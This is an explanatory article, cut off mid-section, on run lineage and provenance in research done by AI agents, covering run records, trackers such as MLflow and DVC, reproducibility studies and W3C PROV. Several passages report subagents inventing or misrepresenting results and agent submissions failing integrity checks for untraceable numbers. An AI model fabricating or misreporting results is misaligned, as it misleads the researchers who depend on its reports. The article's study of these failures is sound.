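# Experiment provenance and run lineage in research carried out by AI agents

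## What is run lineage, and why does it matter when an AI agent does the research?

Run lineage is the chain of links from a reported research result back to the program executions that produced it, and from there to the code, data and any earlier results they used. It is one part of provenance, the record of how a piece of data or a result came to exist. In computational research, a run is one execution of an experiment with fixed code, data and settings. A machine-learning paper may report a few dozen numbers based on hundreds of runs, most of which readers never see.

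For decades people launched experiment runs themselves and kept track of them in notebooks, in file names and, more recently, in experiment trackers, which store each run's settings, metrics and output files. In some projects this work is now done by a research agent, which is a language model with software that lets it run code and read files. The part of that software that executes the model's actions and returns the results is called the harness. The agent can write the code, launch the experiments, read the output and draft the paper. Tang, Hu and colleagues report in *FARS* (2026) that one such system wrote 166 complete papers on 67 AI topics in its first public deployment.

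Some laboratories already build their everyday work around lineage. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the Laguna models commit the inputs and configuration of every run as code to a single repository and give each run a unique ID, so nobody has to piece its history together by hand. Their AI agents, which design and run experiments, can access the same history.

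### One agent's paper, from instruction to draft

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe two such projects in unusual detail. For one, they gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research question of an unpublished human paper: can a language model's "personas", its stable patterns of behaviour, be broken into parts, measured and controlled by changing the model's weights? The agent ran in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, with its own virtual machine, credit for renting graphics processors (GPUs) and $3,000 for model calls. It had, in the end, six days to produce a paper worthy of a leading machine-learning conference.

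The agent planned to show that a trait trained into a model carries over to untrained behaviour. An early test found no such effect, so the agent dropped the claim. It then repeated the negative result on models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, using about seven GPU-hours each time. In the first blind review, an AI reviewer rejected the draft with a score of 3 out of 10, and the agent ran the additional experiments the reviewer demanded. Next, it tested a rival method with the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. After the agent declared the paper finished, the organisers gave it another 24 hours, and it spent nine of them on a last experiment that failed.

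Across this project and its twin, which dealt with detecting when a model for tabular data has become unreliable, the agents ran hundreds of experiments and robustness checks. They left behind a sprawling set of folders and a script that reproduces all the results. The finished personas paper includes only the last of several headline claims, and only the files and logs show how the project got from the first to the last.

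In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent spent about ten weeks redesigning an image-recognition network. It submitted roughly 150 jobs to a shared computing cluster. About 130 of them ran for five minutes or more, the longest for about six days, and together they used around 2,400 GPU-hours to test about a hundred ideas, one change at a time.

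Whenever a change improved on the best result so far, the agent saved it as a commit, a fixed and identifiable version of the code in a version-control system such as Git. Otherwise, the agent undid the change. The commit history therefore contains only the successful changes. The failures are recorded in a research log, which the agent wrote itself, and in the metrics that an experiment tracker stored for every run.

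### The 84.2% cell

An invented example, much smaller than either project, shows how the parts fit together. Suppose that someone asks an agent to improve a program that sorts product reviews into positive and negative ones. The agent hands in a paper, and one cell of its main table reads "84.2% accuracy, mean of three seeds". Behind the cell stand three runs:

| Run | Seed | Correct, out of 1,000 test reviews | Code commit | Hash of data file |
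|---|---|---|---|---|
| run-041 | 11 | 837 (83.7%) | 7c1e9a4 | b81f… |
| run-042 | 12 | 841 (84.1%) | 7c1e9a4 | b81f… |
| run-043 | 13 | 848 (84.8%) | 7c1e9a4 | b81f… |

The seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. Training a neural network uses random numbers, for instance to set the initial weights and shuffle the examples. The same code therefore gives slightly different results with different seeds, so researchers report an average across seeds. The configuration is the set of settings a run started with. Here all three runs used a learning rate of 0.0003 and ten epochs (passes through the training data).

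All three runs also read the same data snapshot, a fixed and identifiable copy of the data. It is one file with 9,000 reviews for training and 1,000 for testing. Its content hash, which begins with b81f, is a short code computed from the file's contents, so changing one letter in one review would change the hash. Such hashes are in ordinary use. For example, *Infinity Machine* (2026), an account of an agent system for research, mentions a public deposit for each published result that includes checksums made with SHA-256, a common hash function.

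The last part is the environment, meaning the software versions, hardware and outside services a run depends on. A newer version of a library can change the last digit of an accuracy figure, or cause bigger problems. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, therefore promises reproducible scores only for a list of pinned library versions.

All these facts together are the provenance of the cell. Its run lineage is the set of links between them: from the cell to three runs, and from each run to one commit and one data file. (W3C PROV, a standard from the body that also sets standards for the web, supplies a common vocabulary for such links.)

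A reader who has this chain can add up the correct answers, 2,526 out of 3,000, and confirm the 84.2%. They can see that the three runs share their code and configuration and differ only in the seed, and read the code at commit 7c1e9a4 to check whether it matches the method in the paper. They can hash the data file they downloaded and compare the result with b81f. If they repeat run-042 in the same environment, they can expect a result close to 84.1%.

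Without the chain, the same reader can judge only whether 84.2% is plausible. They might rebuild the experiment from the paper's description and get 82.9%. The gap could come from an unlucky seed, a newer library or a different version of the reviews, or the agent could have written down a number that no run produced. The reader could not tell from the paper which explanation is right.

Even a complete chain behind one cell leads back only to seeds 11, 12 and 13. A reader needs a list of all the runs to learn whether the agent also tried seeds 14 to 20 and left them out.

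A single wrong reference can also break a run's lineage. The workshop version of *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026), a study of experiments run by language models, cited a commit that did not contain the trial ledgers behind its numbers, and a later version had to cite a replacement. Each ledger entry holds a trial identifier, metrics, the decision taken, and references to the code change and raw log. The release does not include the code changes or logs, so readers can recompute the reported metrics from the ledgers but cannot check the entries against the logs they came from.

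### What changes when the researcher is an agent

Someone who doubts a colleague's table can ask the colleague, who may remember that the second run crashed and that she restarted it with a smaller batch. An agent can't be asked in the same way, because the text the model had in view while it worked is gone when the session ends, unless the harness saved it. In the personas project, a software fault forced five resets, and after each one the agent resumed from its project files and a short note about the error. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner start a fresh session for every round of work by design, and a memory file carries over what the agent has tried. The same model can be questioned afterwards, but its answer will be new text generated from whatever files remain. Repeating the project doesn't recover the original path either,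 since rerunning a session will produce different proposals, as *Infinity Machine* notes.

Agents also make runs cheaper, so there are many more of them. Chen and colleagues had agents search for training methods that reduce failures such as deception and flattery in small language models. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, each using about half an hour of training on a single GPU. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model calls, while the team paid its human researchers $150 an hour. The best agent method for each failure was selected from roughly 150 scored ones, and the team points out that this biases its score upwards, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be a lucky one. A score of 84.2% from the only three runs anyone tried is better evidence than the same score from the best of 150 attempts, but the two look identical in a results table.

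Readers also cannot judge the experiments by the quality of the writing. *How Is FARS, The Fully Automated Research System?* (Mao, 2026) examines the code behind one FARS paper, on a method named "Cap-and-Spill". The code passed on 16 tokens (units of text) at a step where it should have passed on 27, silently dropping some. Mao judged the paper "deceptively well-written" and fundamentally flawed. That is one reader's verdict on one paper, and agents do not always write well. The human reviewer of the personas paper, for example, gave it the lowest mark for clarity. But a language model can write a confident results paragraph whether or not the results exist, so polished writing is no longer even a weak sign of careful experiments.

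However, agent research has an advantage over human research because it can be recorded in more detail. An agent works through its harness, which can save every command, file edit and returned output as it happens. This step-by-step log is called the agent's trajectory.

The idea of self-documenting research is older than language models. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) trace it to the "Robot Scientist" programme in yeast genetics two decades ago, whose machines logged their hypotheses and provenance in a form other programs could read.

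Reading such logs takes a long time, though. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the essay that summarises the personas and tabular-data projects, reports that the team spent over a hundred hours on the agents' logs. The logs and container files behind *Identical Runs, Different Results* total 43 gigabytes, and the public release omits them.

### Does the record exist, is it true, and is the science sound?

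People who discuss agent research often conflate these three questions, and they can mistake a good answer to one for an answer to all three.

The easiest thing to check is whether the runs exist. For the 84.2% cell, that means looking for logs of runs 041 to 043, commit 7c1e9a4 and a data file with the right hash. Ding and colleagues reviewed the public material on 24 research systems and found that 83% had released their code but only 38% had released the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. With the code alone, a reader can tell which program could have produced 84.2%, but not whether it did. A missing record does not make a number false, because the agent may have run everything properly and deleted the logs to save space.

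Making sure a run's record is true is harder than making sure it exists. The log of run-042 contains the figure 84.1%, but the program may have printed it or the agent may have typed it in. Commit 7c1e9a4 may not be the code that ran, because the agent may have made one more edit before launching and never committed it. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which subagents, helpers to which the main agent had handed part of the work, invented or misrepresented results. The main agent had instructions to double-check their work and caught all five, so none reached the final draft. If the subagents' summaries had been the only record, it would have been wrong in five places.

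Even when every entry is accurate, the hashes match and the arithmetic is right, the 84.2% supports no conclusion about new reviews if 300 of the 1,000 test reviews also appear among the training reviews. It also doesn't show that the new method is better if the old one scored 83.9% on a single seed, because the new method's own three runs differ by 1.1 points. The record helps a critic who has the data file search it for duplicates, but the critic has to think of looking.

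In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had agents write follow-ups to published and forthcoming papers in physics, chemistry and other fields, and graded the integrity of each submission separately from its completeness and quality. Every number had to trace to an entry in the logs. Of 135 submissions, 21 passed the integrity check, which covered untraceable numbers and other forms of misreporting. None of the 21 was both complete and good enough for the scientist who had set the problem.

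The tabular-data project of Kirgis and colleagues had a similar outcome. The team reviewed the model calls and code and found no sign that the agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments, and the agent had supplied code to reproduce every result. But an author of the human paper on the same question gave the agent's paper 1 point out of 6. The agent had tested a handful of signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

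## What has to be recorded so that a single run can be reconstructed?

A run record should let another person execute the same program on the same data with the same settings and compare the new result with the old one. It needs to include the code, data, configuration, seeds and environment. If the run used a language model, the record also needs the model's prompts, version and settings.

Releasing the code alone is rarely enough to reconstruct a run. Samuel and Mietchen (2024) measured how often it is in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*. A Jupyter notebook is a file that combines code, its output and explanatory text, so a rerun can be compared with the saved output. They searched PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, for articles that mention Jupyter notebooks and GitHub, the code-sharing site. They found 27,271 notebooks, and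 an automated pipeline tried to rerun 15,817 of those written in Python.

| Step | Notebooks |
|---|---|
| The pipeline tried to install the required packages | 15,817 |
| The packages installed | 10,388 |
| The notebook ran to the end without an error | 1,203 |
| The output matched the original | 879 |

Of the notebooks whose packages installed, 11.6% ran without an error and 8.5% gave the original result. The paper's figure for matching results is 5.56% because it is a share of all 15,817 notebooks. In an earlier study of notebooks on GitHub, summarised in *Understanding experiments and research practices for reproducibility*, 24.11% ran and 4.03% gave the same results.

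These figures understate what a patient reader could recover, because the pipeline made no repairs, and Samuel and Mietchen note that many of the errors are easy to fix by hand in a single notebook. But a reader who has to guess which package version the author used can't tell whether a different result comes from the guess or from the original work.

### Code, including the edits nobody committed

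The usual way to identify code is by its commit. For run-042, one of the three runs behind the 84.2%, the commit is 7c1e9a4. MLflow, an open-source experiment tracker, stores the commit automatically when a program starts inside a Git repository, along with the name of the source file and the user.

A recorded commit hash is misleading if the agent edited the code after that commit and before the run. Suppose the agent commits 7c1e9a4, changes one line so that the classifier reads the first 512 tokens of each review instead of the first 256, launches the run, and then undoes the change. A reader who checks out 7c1e9a4 gets the 256-token program and a different score, with no hint of the reason. Agents edit and launch in quick succession, so this can easily happen dozens of times in a project.

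The record of a run needs the diff as well as the commit. The diff is the line-by-line difference between the commit and the files on disk at launch. Since version 3.4, MLflow has had an experimental feature for language-model applications that stores the branch, the commit and the diff of any uncommitted changes. According to its documentation, a new branch, a new commit or a switch between clean and edited files starts a new version. Anyone who makes several uncommitted edits in a row on the same commit should therefore check that each edit has its own diff.

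Git's ordinary diff covers only files that Git already tracks, so a new helper file that the agent never added to the repository is in neither the commit nor the diff. Committing everything, including new files, before each launch is simpler and avoids this problem. Sacred, an experiment tracker for Python, has an option that prevents a run from starting while there are uncommitted changes.

The record also needs the exact command, because the same commit can contain several scripts, each with its own options. For a notebook, it needs the order in which the author ran the cells (blocks of code). An author can run cell 5, go back to change cell 2 and run cell 5 again, and the saved output will then depend on steps that a reader can't see by going through the notebook from top to bottom. Samuel and Mietchen list this among the possible reasons why 324 notebooks ran without an error but gave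 different results.

A commit identifier is also useless once the repository is gone. When the two researchers first collected their notebooks in 2021, 49 of the repositories that papers mentioned were no longer available, and all 49 were still missing two years later.

### Data

The record of a run has to include a content hash of each data file, because a file name doesn't identify a version of the data. If the agent removes some duplicate reviews from `reviews.csv` and saves the result under the same name, the records of runs before and after the change will have the same file name but different hashes.

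A hash can confirm that a file is the right one, but nobody can rebuild the file from it, so the record also has to point to a stored copy. DVC (Data Version Control), which works alongside Git, moves the data file into a separate store and leaves a small text file with the hash in the repository. When someone goes back to an old commit, DVC can fetch the data that belonged to it, as long as the store still exists.

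Web addresses have the same weakness as file names. The introductory example in MLflow's guide to dataset tracking loads a table of wine ratings from an address that points to the current version of a GitHub repository, so the address stays the same if someone edits the table. The guide's code also creates a dataset object with a digest, a short identifier that MLflow computes, which would reveal the edit.

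However, not every digest covers the whole file. In MLflow, the digest of a standard dataset depends on the data's content and structure. For a dataset registered only by its description, the digest covers only the name, source and schema (the list of columns and their types), so the data can change without affecting the digest. For large evaluation datasets, MLflow hashes only a sample of rows, which its source code takes from the beginning and end of the table. If someone corrected the label of review 500 out of 1,000, that digest could stay the same, while a SHA-256 hash of the complete file would change.

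The record should also identify which rows the program used for training and which for testing, unless the file marks them. Describing the columns helps too. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, agents had to predict whether flights would leave late, and the instructions described one column as the scheduled departure time. It held the actual departure time, which nobody knows before the plane leaves. The comparison between agents was unaffected because they all received the same data and description, but a hash could not have revealed the mistake.

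Sometimes the data is missing. Of the notebooks that Samuel and Mietchen tried to run, 1,249 stopped because they couldn't find or open a file. Typically, the author had left the data out of the repository or had written a path that existed only on their own computer.

### Configuration, after defaults and overrides

The settings of a run usually come from several places. For run-042, suppose the configuration file `reviews.yaml` sets the learning rate to 0.001, and the agent's launch command overrides it with 0.0003. Neither sets the weight decay, which controls how strongly training pulls the weights towards zero, so the run uses 0.01, the default for the AdamW training algorithm in the PyTorch machine-learning library.

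The program should record the final value of every setting after it has combined all its sources, just before training begins. The configuration file alone may omit weight decay and have the wrong learning rate if the launch command overrides it. The launch command would then have the right learning rate but few other settings. The record should include defaults, because a later library version may change them.

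Sacred combines the defaults, configuration files and command-line changes, and stores the result. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, researchers developing the Laguna models register each job's configuration before launching it, so a run can't start without one.

Many researchers rely instead on automatic logging, which requires one additional line of code. How much it captures depends on the library. For scikit-learn, a library for classical machine learning, MLflow reads the parameters from the model object, including those left at their defaults. For PyTorch, MLflow's automatic logging works only with models trained through PyTorch Lightning, an add-on that organises the training loop. Even then, it omits arguments left at their default values when training was started, and if the program uses several optimisers, it logs only the first one's parameters. An agent that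 writes its own PyTorch training loop, as agents often do, has to log the configuration itself.

Limits on time and memory also belong in the configuration. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, every experiment an agent launched had to finish within 120 seconds. A program that barely meets such a limit on one machine could fail on a slower one, even with the same code and settings.

### Seeds, and why the same seed can give a different score

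A training program often has more than one random number generator. Python and the numerical library NumPy each have their own, and PyTorch has separate ones for the processor and each GPU. The helper processes that load training data may also have their own. If the agent sets only Python's seed to 12, PyTorch will still choose different initial weights on each run. The record should therefore name each generator and the seed it received, rather than just "Seed: 12".

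The record should also show whether the program used the seed. In the two larger experiments of *Identical Runs, Different Results*, each run has a seed number that no part of the code reads. The paper states this, but someone who saw only a results table with a "seed" column would reasonably assume that they could repeat a run by entering its seed.

Even with every seed fixed, a neural network trained twice on the same GPU may not end up with exactly the same weights. The reason is rounding. Computers store most numbers in a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. In single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits:

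- (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0, because the 1 is too small to register in the first sum.
- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads. For some operations, the order in which it adds the partial sums depends on which thread finishes first, which varies between executions. The resulting differences are normally far smaller than in the example. But each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the differences can grow over thousands of steps until the model classifies a few borderline reviews differently. In run-042, each such review changes the accuracy by 0.1 points.

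PyTorch has a setting that restricts it to operations with a fixed order and stops it with an error if none is available. The setting usually slows training and doesn't guarantee the same result on another type of GPU or with another version of the library. The record should include whether the setting was on, because this determines whether a reader should expect an identical result or a similar one.

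How closely a rerun matches the original depends on the program. *Identical Runs, Different Results* measures models by their AUC, here the probability that a model ranks a late flight above a punctual one. When the researchers retrained delivered models from scratch, the AUC was within about 0.0002 of the recorded value in the cases they checked. Those models were collections of decision trees trained on CPUs, and a large neural network trained on several GPUs could differ by more. The best way to measure the variation is to run the same configuration and seed twice and record the difference.

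### Environment

Missing software was by far the most common reason for failure in the notebook study. Of the 9,100 notebooks that stopped with an error, 6,588 did so because Python could not find or import a module, usually because a package was missing. The pipeline recorded only the first error in each notebook, so some may have had other problems.

A list of packages is not always enough. Installation failed for 5,429 notebooks, and Samuel and Mietchen suspect that dependencies of the listed packages were the cause. A good record therefore includes the exact version of everything installed, even packages that don't appear in the program's code.

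The study also gives some evidence that version lists affect results as well as whether the program runs. Of the 324 notebooks that ran but gave different results, one came with a requirements file. Of the 879 with matching results, 353 had a requirements file and 344 had a setup file, which can also list packages; some had both. When a repository listed nothing, the pipeline installed a standard collection of data-science packages, in versions that may have differed from the author's. This is a correlation, and people who list their packages may be more careful in other ways. About three quarters of all notebooks came from repositories with ten or more notebooks, so a few tidy projects could account for much of the pattern. Still, Samuel and Mietchen point out that the other obvious explanations, such as random numbers or changing data, would not be expected to correlate so closely with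 the presence of a package list.

They also had to change the code of their own pipeline when they reran it in 2023, two years after the first run, to deal with outdated functions and package conflicts.

A container image is a more thorough solution. It is a file that bundles a program's operating-system libraries, language version and packages so that they can be started together on another machine. An image's name can later point to a new image, so the record should include the image's content hash. For runs in Docker, the most widely used container software, MLflow automatically stores the image's name.

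A container doesn't include the hardware or the GPU driver, so the record should list both separately. It should also give the number of GPUs, because splitting the work differently changes the order of additions, which can affect rounding. If run-042 used one GPU and a reader reruns it on four, the last digit of the result may differ.

### When a language model takes part

The records a run needs depend on whether the experiment itself calls a language model. In the example, the agent wrote and launched the classifier, but the classifier doesn't use the agent, so anyone with the code and data can repeat run-042 without a language model. If the program instead sent each review to a hosted model for a label, repeating the run would mean calling that model again.

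In both cases, the same things need to be stored:

- the full text of every prompt, including the instructions that the harness adds;
- the exact model version and the version of the harness;
- the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model chooses its words, such as the temperature;
- the trajectory, including the output of every tool call, such as a command or a web search.

The record has to include the results of web searches and database queries, because the same query can return something else later. If the record contains only the query, a reader can't tell what information the agent had when it chose, for example, a learning rate.

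MLflow's *Version Tracking for LLM Applications and AI Agents* shows how to store a trace of every model call and link it to a Git commit. The calls in its example specify a model name, a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 1,000 tokens. If there is no Git repository, the example code uses the label "local-dev" instead of a commit. All versions written outside a repository would then share one label, so an agent that copied the example into an ordinary folder would have complete traces but no way to match them to the code that produced them.

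Unset options cause the same problem here as in training. None of the runs in *Identical Runs, Different Results* specified how much reasoning the model should do before answering, so the services used each model's default, which was the highest level for the two GLM models. A record of only the settings that were passed would omit this choice, which affects both cost and quality.

The paper also measures how much results vary between repeated sessions of the same agent. In its second experiment, three agents each worked on the flight task with two models, and each combination ran 52 times with the same data, prompt and budget. For a typical combination, the standard deviation of the final AUC was 0.0107, about fifty times the roughly 0.0002 difference between a delivered program's score and its score after retraining. Reproducing an agent's result therefore means saving the program it wrote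 and running that program again.

Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks its most likely next word, reduces the randomness but doesn't remove it. *Identical Runs, Different Results* cites an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues (2026) on a benchmark of software bugs. In it, ten runs of the same agent at temperature 0 had success rates with a standard deviation of more than 1.5 percentage points.

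The model version is the hardest part to record. In the flight experiments, the researchers fixed the version of every agent and the name of every model. The models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, but the researchers used them through hosted services. The service chose which build of a model answered each request, so the researchers did not record the build. They note that the build, load and routing behind a hosted model can change at any time.

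If a provider changes or withdraws a hosted model, researchers cannot restore it from their records. Readers can then only reanalyse the stored prompts and answers. For instance, they could check whether a withdrawn model's labels for 1,000 reviews give the reported accuracy, but they could not find out how it would have labelled another thousand. Researchers who need to query the same model again later can run an open-weight model on their own machines, store the weight files with their hashes, and save a container with the software that runs it.

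### What the tools record automatically

Weights & Biases is a commercial experiment tracker with a similar purpose to MLflow. The table compares the two with Sacred and DVC.

| Part of the record | MLflow | Weights & Biases | Sacred | DVC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Commit, if the program runs in a Git repository; diff only with the experimental feature | Commit and diff, with code saving switched on | Source files and commit | Uses the Git commit |
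| Data | Digest, once the program logs the dataset; automatic for some libraries | Version and checksum, once the program logs the files | Files that the program opens through Sacred | Hash of every file the user has declared |
| Configuration | Automatic for supported libraries, otherwise by hand | By hand, or through add-ons for some libraries | Automatic, after overrides | Values the user has declared as parameters |
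| Seed | By hand, if no library parameter contains it | By hand | Automatic: Sacred picks a seed if the user doesn't | By hand, as a parameter |
| Environment | Docker image name; package list with saved models | Package list, with code saving switched on; use of processor and GPU | Package versions and details of the machine | Not recorded |

Each tool has a different gap. DVC links code, data and results well, but a DVC project can have perfect data hashes and no record of the PyTorch version. Sacred captures the configuration and seed particularly well, but it writes nothing to permanent storage until the user tells it where. The two general-purpose trackers record little if a program only starts a run. For example, if the agent's program only opens a run in MLflow and then trains a model with its own PyTorch loop, MLflow will record the source file, user and commit, but not the learning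 rate, seed, data hash or accuracy.

A few lines of code can record all of these. MLflow has separate functions for logging parameters, metrics and datasets, and tags can hold anything else, such as the type of GPU. The weakness is that the program being recorded has to contain those lines, so an agent that writes the program also decides which values to log.

### The complete record of run-042

The table below shows what a full record of the second of the three runs could look like. The example and all its values are invented.

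| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | run-042, started 14 September 2026, 10:22 UTC, finished normally after 19 minutes |
| Command | `python train.py --config reviews.yaml --lr 0.0003 --seed 12` |
| Code | Commit 7c1e9a4; no uncommitted changes and no untracked files at launch |
| Data | `reviews.csv`, 10,000 reviews, SHA-256 hash b81f…, copy in the project's data store; rows 1–9,000 for training, rows 9,001–10,000 for testing |
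| Configuration | Learning rate 0.0003 (command line, replacing 0.001 in the file); 10 epochs, batch size 32, maximum length 256 tokens (file); AdamW with weight decay 0.01 (library default) |
| Seeds | 12 for Python, NumPy and PyTorch (processor and GPU); one data-loading process, also 12; PyTorch's deterministic setting off |
| Software | Python 3.12.8, PyTorch 2.7.1, NumPy 2.2.6; complete list of 61 packages; container image with hash 5d0c… |
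| Hardware | One NVIDIA A100 GPU with 40 GB of memory; driver version 570.133.20 |
| Result | 841 of 1,000 test reviews correct (84.1%) |
| Output files | Training log (hash 90ae…), predictions for all 1,000 test reviews (hash 3f72…), trained weights (hash c4d8…) |
| Agent | Hosted model, version dated 14 August 2026; temperature 1.0, reasoning level "high" (both provider defaults); harness version 3.2.0; prompt file with hash e15b… |
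| Trajectory | Session 7, launch at step 212; complete log with all tool outputs (hash 27fa…) |

The list of predictions takes up a few kilobytes and lets a reader compare the 1,000 predictions with the labels in `reviews.csv` and count the 841 correct ones in a second, without a GPU. The saved weights allow a slightly stronger check, since the reader can run the trained model on the test reviews again. Retraining with the same command takes 19 minutes and tests the whole procedure. Because the deterministic setting was off, retraining could reasonably give an accuracy of 83.9% or 84.3%, but a result of 79% would be suspicious.

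If the hosted model disappears next year, all three checks will still work, because none of them needs the agent. The last two rows would then be useful only for explaining where the program came from and why the agent chose these settings.

The records of run-041 and run-043 would list the same code, data, configuration and software, but different seeds, times, results, output files and trajectory steps. None of the three records contains 84.2%, which is calculated by averaging their results.

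## How are single runs linked into one history?

To trace the 84.2% back, a reader needs the three run records, a record of the averaging step, and a list of what every step read and wrote. Together these records form a graph in which arrows connect files and numbers to the program executions that used or produced them.

PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, is a widely used vocabulary for such graphs. According to Dublin Core, which maintains metadata standards, PROV grew out of a W3C group that collected use cases in 2009 and 2010. A working group took over in 2011 and published twelve documents on 30 April 2013, including four Recommendations, W3C's name for its finished standards.

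### Entities, activities and agents

Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, describe the data model at the centre of the standard. It has three basic types:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a web page or a number.
- An activity is something that happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities, such as a training run.
- An agent is something that bears some responsibility for an activity, for an entity or for what another agent does. It can be a person, an organisation or running software, so the person who set the task is an agent in PROV just as the research agent is.

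Because an entity has "fixed aspects", something that changes can be described as more than one entity. Moreau and Missier give the example of a car driven from Boston to Cambridge. The car in Boston and the car in Cambridge can be two entities, with the drive as the activity between them. Two versions of `reviews.csv` are likewise two entities, and putting the content hash in each entity's name distinguishes them.

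Six relations do most of the work:

| Relation | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity began to use an entity | run-042 read the reviews file |
| wasGeneratedBy | An activity finished producing an entity | run-042 produced the 84.1% |
| wasDerivedFrom | An entity came from another one or owes something to it | The 84.2% depends on the 84.1% |
| wasAssociatedWith | An agent had a role in an activity | The research agent launched run-042 |
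| wasAttributedTo | An agent bears some responsibility for an entity | The research agent answers for the table cell |
| actedOnBehalfOf | An agent acted for another, which keeps some responsibility | The research agent worked for the person who set the task |

Most of these arrows point backwards in time, from a result to the things it came from.

### The 84.2% cell in PROV notation

PROV-N is a PROV notation for human readers. The lines below cover run-042, the averaging step and the agents. The prefix `prov:` marks words from the standard, and `ex:` marks names made up for the example.

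```
entity(ex:reviews-b81f)
entity(ex:code-7c1e9a4)
activity(ex:run-042, 2026-09-14T10:22:00, 2026-09-14T10:41:00,
         [ ex:seed=12 ])
used(ex:run-042, ex:reviews-b81f)
used(ex:run-042, ex:code-7c1e9a4)

entity(ex:acc-042, [ prov:value="84.1" %% xsd:decimal ])
wasGeneratedBy(ex:acc-042, ex:run-042)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:acc-042, ex:reviews-b81f)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:acc-042, ex:code-7c1e9a4)

activity(ex:average)
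used(ex:average, ex:acc-041)
used(ex:average, ex:acc-042)
used(ex:average, ex:acc-043)

entity(ex:cell, [ prov:value="84.2" %% xsd:decimal ])
wasGeneratedBy(ex:cell, ex:average)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:cell, ex:acc-041)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:cell, ex:acc-042)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:cell, ex:acc-043)

agent(ex:research-agent, [ prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent' ])
agent(ex:maria, [ prov:type='prov:Person' ])
wasAssociatedWith(ex:run-042, ex:research-agent)
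wasAttributedTo(ex:cell, ex:research-agent)
actedOnBehalfOf(ex:research-agent, ex:maria)
```

The lines for run-041 and run-043 would look the same, with their own names, times, seeds and values.

The cell is an entity separate from its value. Moreau and Missier illustrate this with two entities that both have the value 4, one being the length of the text "abcd" and the other the sum of 3 and 1. If a different experiment in the same project also scores 84.2%, that score is a separate entity with its own history, and a reader can't tell which one the paper reports by searching the files for "84.2".

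The notation lists derivations separately because they don't follow from use and generation. In Moreau and Missier's example, a painter mixes some paint that never reaches the canvas, so the finished picture doesn't derive from that paint. Similarly, if run-042 also opens a file of last week's scores just to print them in its log next to the new one, the run has used that file, but the 84.1% doesn't depend on it. Whoever writes the record has to decide which derivations to include, and the standard has no rule for this.

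An association can also name a plan, the steps an agent intended to follow, so the task description Maria gave the agent could be recorded as the plan. Delegation can have several levels. When a main agent hands work to subagents, as in the personas project, each subagent acts on behalf of the main agent, which acts on behalf of the organisers. A record with those links would show which subagent supplied an invented result.

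### Backward: which data and code produced this number?

A backward query starts at a result and follows the arrows to its sources. For the cell, it takes five steps:

1. Start at `ex:cell`. Its `wasGeneratedBy` line leads to `ex:average`.
2. The `used` lines of `ex:average` lead to the three accuracies.
3. The `wasGeneratedBy` line of each accuracy leads to run-041, run-042 or run-043.
4. The `used` lines of all three runs lead to the same two entities, `ex:reviews-b81f` and `ex:code-7c1e9a4`.
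5. Neither of these has a `wasGeneratedBy` line, so the search ends.

The answer is three runs, one data file and one commit, but it is incomplete. The record of the averaging step lists three numbers but no code, so a reader can't tell whether a script calculated the 84.2% or the language model worked it out while writing the table.

This query follows every `used` line, so if run-042 had opened the file with last week's scores, the query would have returned that file too. A query that follows only `wasDerivedFrom` would leave the file out, but it has a different problem. The cell derives from the 84.1%, which derives from the reviews, so the cell obviously derives from the reviews, but PROV has no general rule for drawing that conclusion. Moreau (2013) told the working group's mailing list that its members had reached no consensus on the matter.

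An error in a file doesn't always affect everything derived from it. Suppose one program extracts the column names from a data file of labelled reviews, and another uses them to label the axes of a plot. Each step is a derivation, but a wrongly labelled review in the file has no effect on the plot. So the person who writes a lineage query has to decide whether to follow the whole chain of derivations.

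### Forward: which results depend on this faulty file?

Now suppose Maria finds 40 mislabeled reviews in the data file. She needs a forward query, which follows the arrows in the opposite direction, from a source to everything that came from it.

Another run in the project, run-035, compared several learning rates on the same reviews and wrote the best one, 0.0003, to `best_lr.json`. Later, run-050 read the rate from that file, trained a classifier on hotel reviews and scored 88.0%.

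1. The activities that used `ex:reviews-b81f` are run-035, run-041, run-042 and run-043.
2. They generated `best_lr.json` and the three accuracies.
3. Run-050 used `best_lr.json`, and the averaging step used the accuracies.
4. These two activities generated the 88.0% and the 84.2%. Nothing used either number, so the search ends.

Maria would probably have thought to check the 84.2% herself. She could easily have missed the 88.0%, because run-050 never opened the faulty file. The 88.0% may still be a correct measurement, but with the right labels another learning rate might have scored best. A forward query gives her a list of results to check, some of which may be fine. If all 40 errors are among the test reviews, she can recalculate the 84.2% from the saved predictions. If some are among the training reviews, she has to train the models again.

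The query found the hotel result only because run-050 read the learning rate from a file. For runs 041 to 043, the agent typed 0.0003 into the launch command, so the graph has no arrow from run-035 to them. The missing arrows make no difference for those runs, since they read the faulty file anyway. If the agent had also typed the rate for run-050, the 88.0% would be missing from Maria's list, because a query can only find steps recorded in the graph.

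### What PROV leaves open

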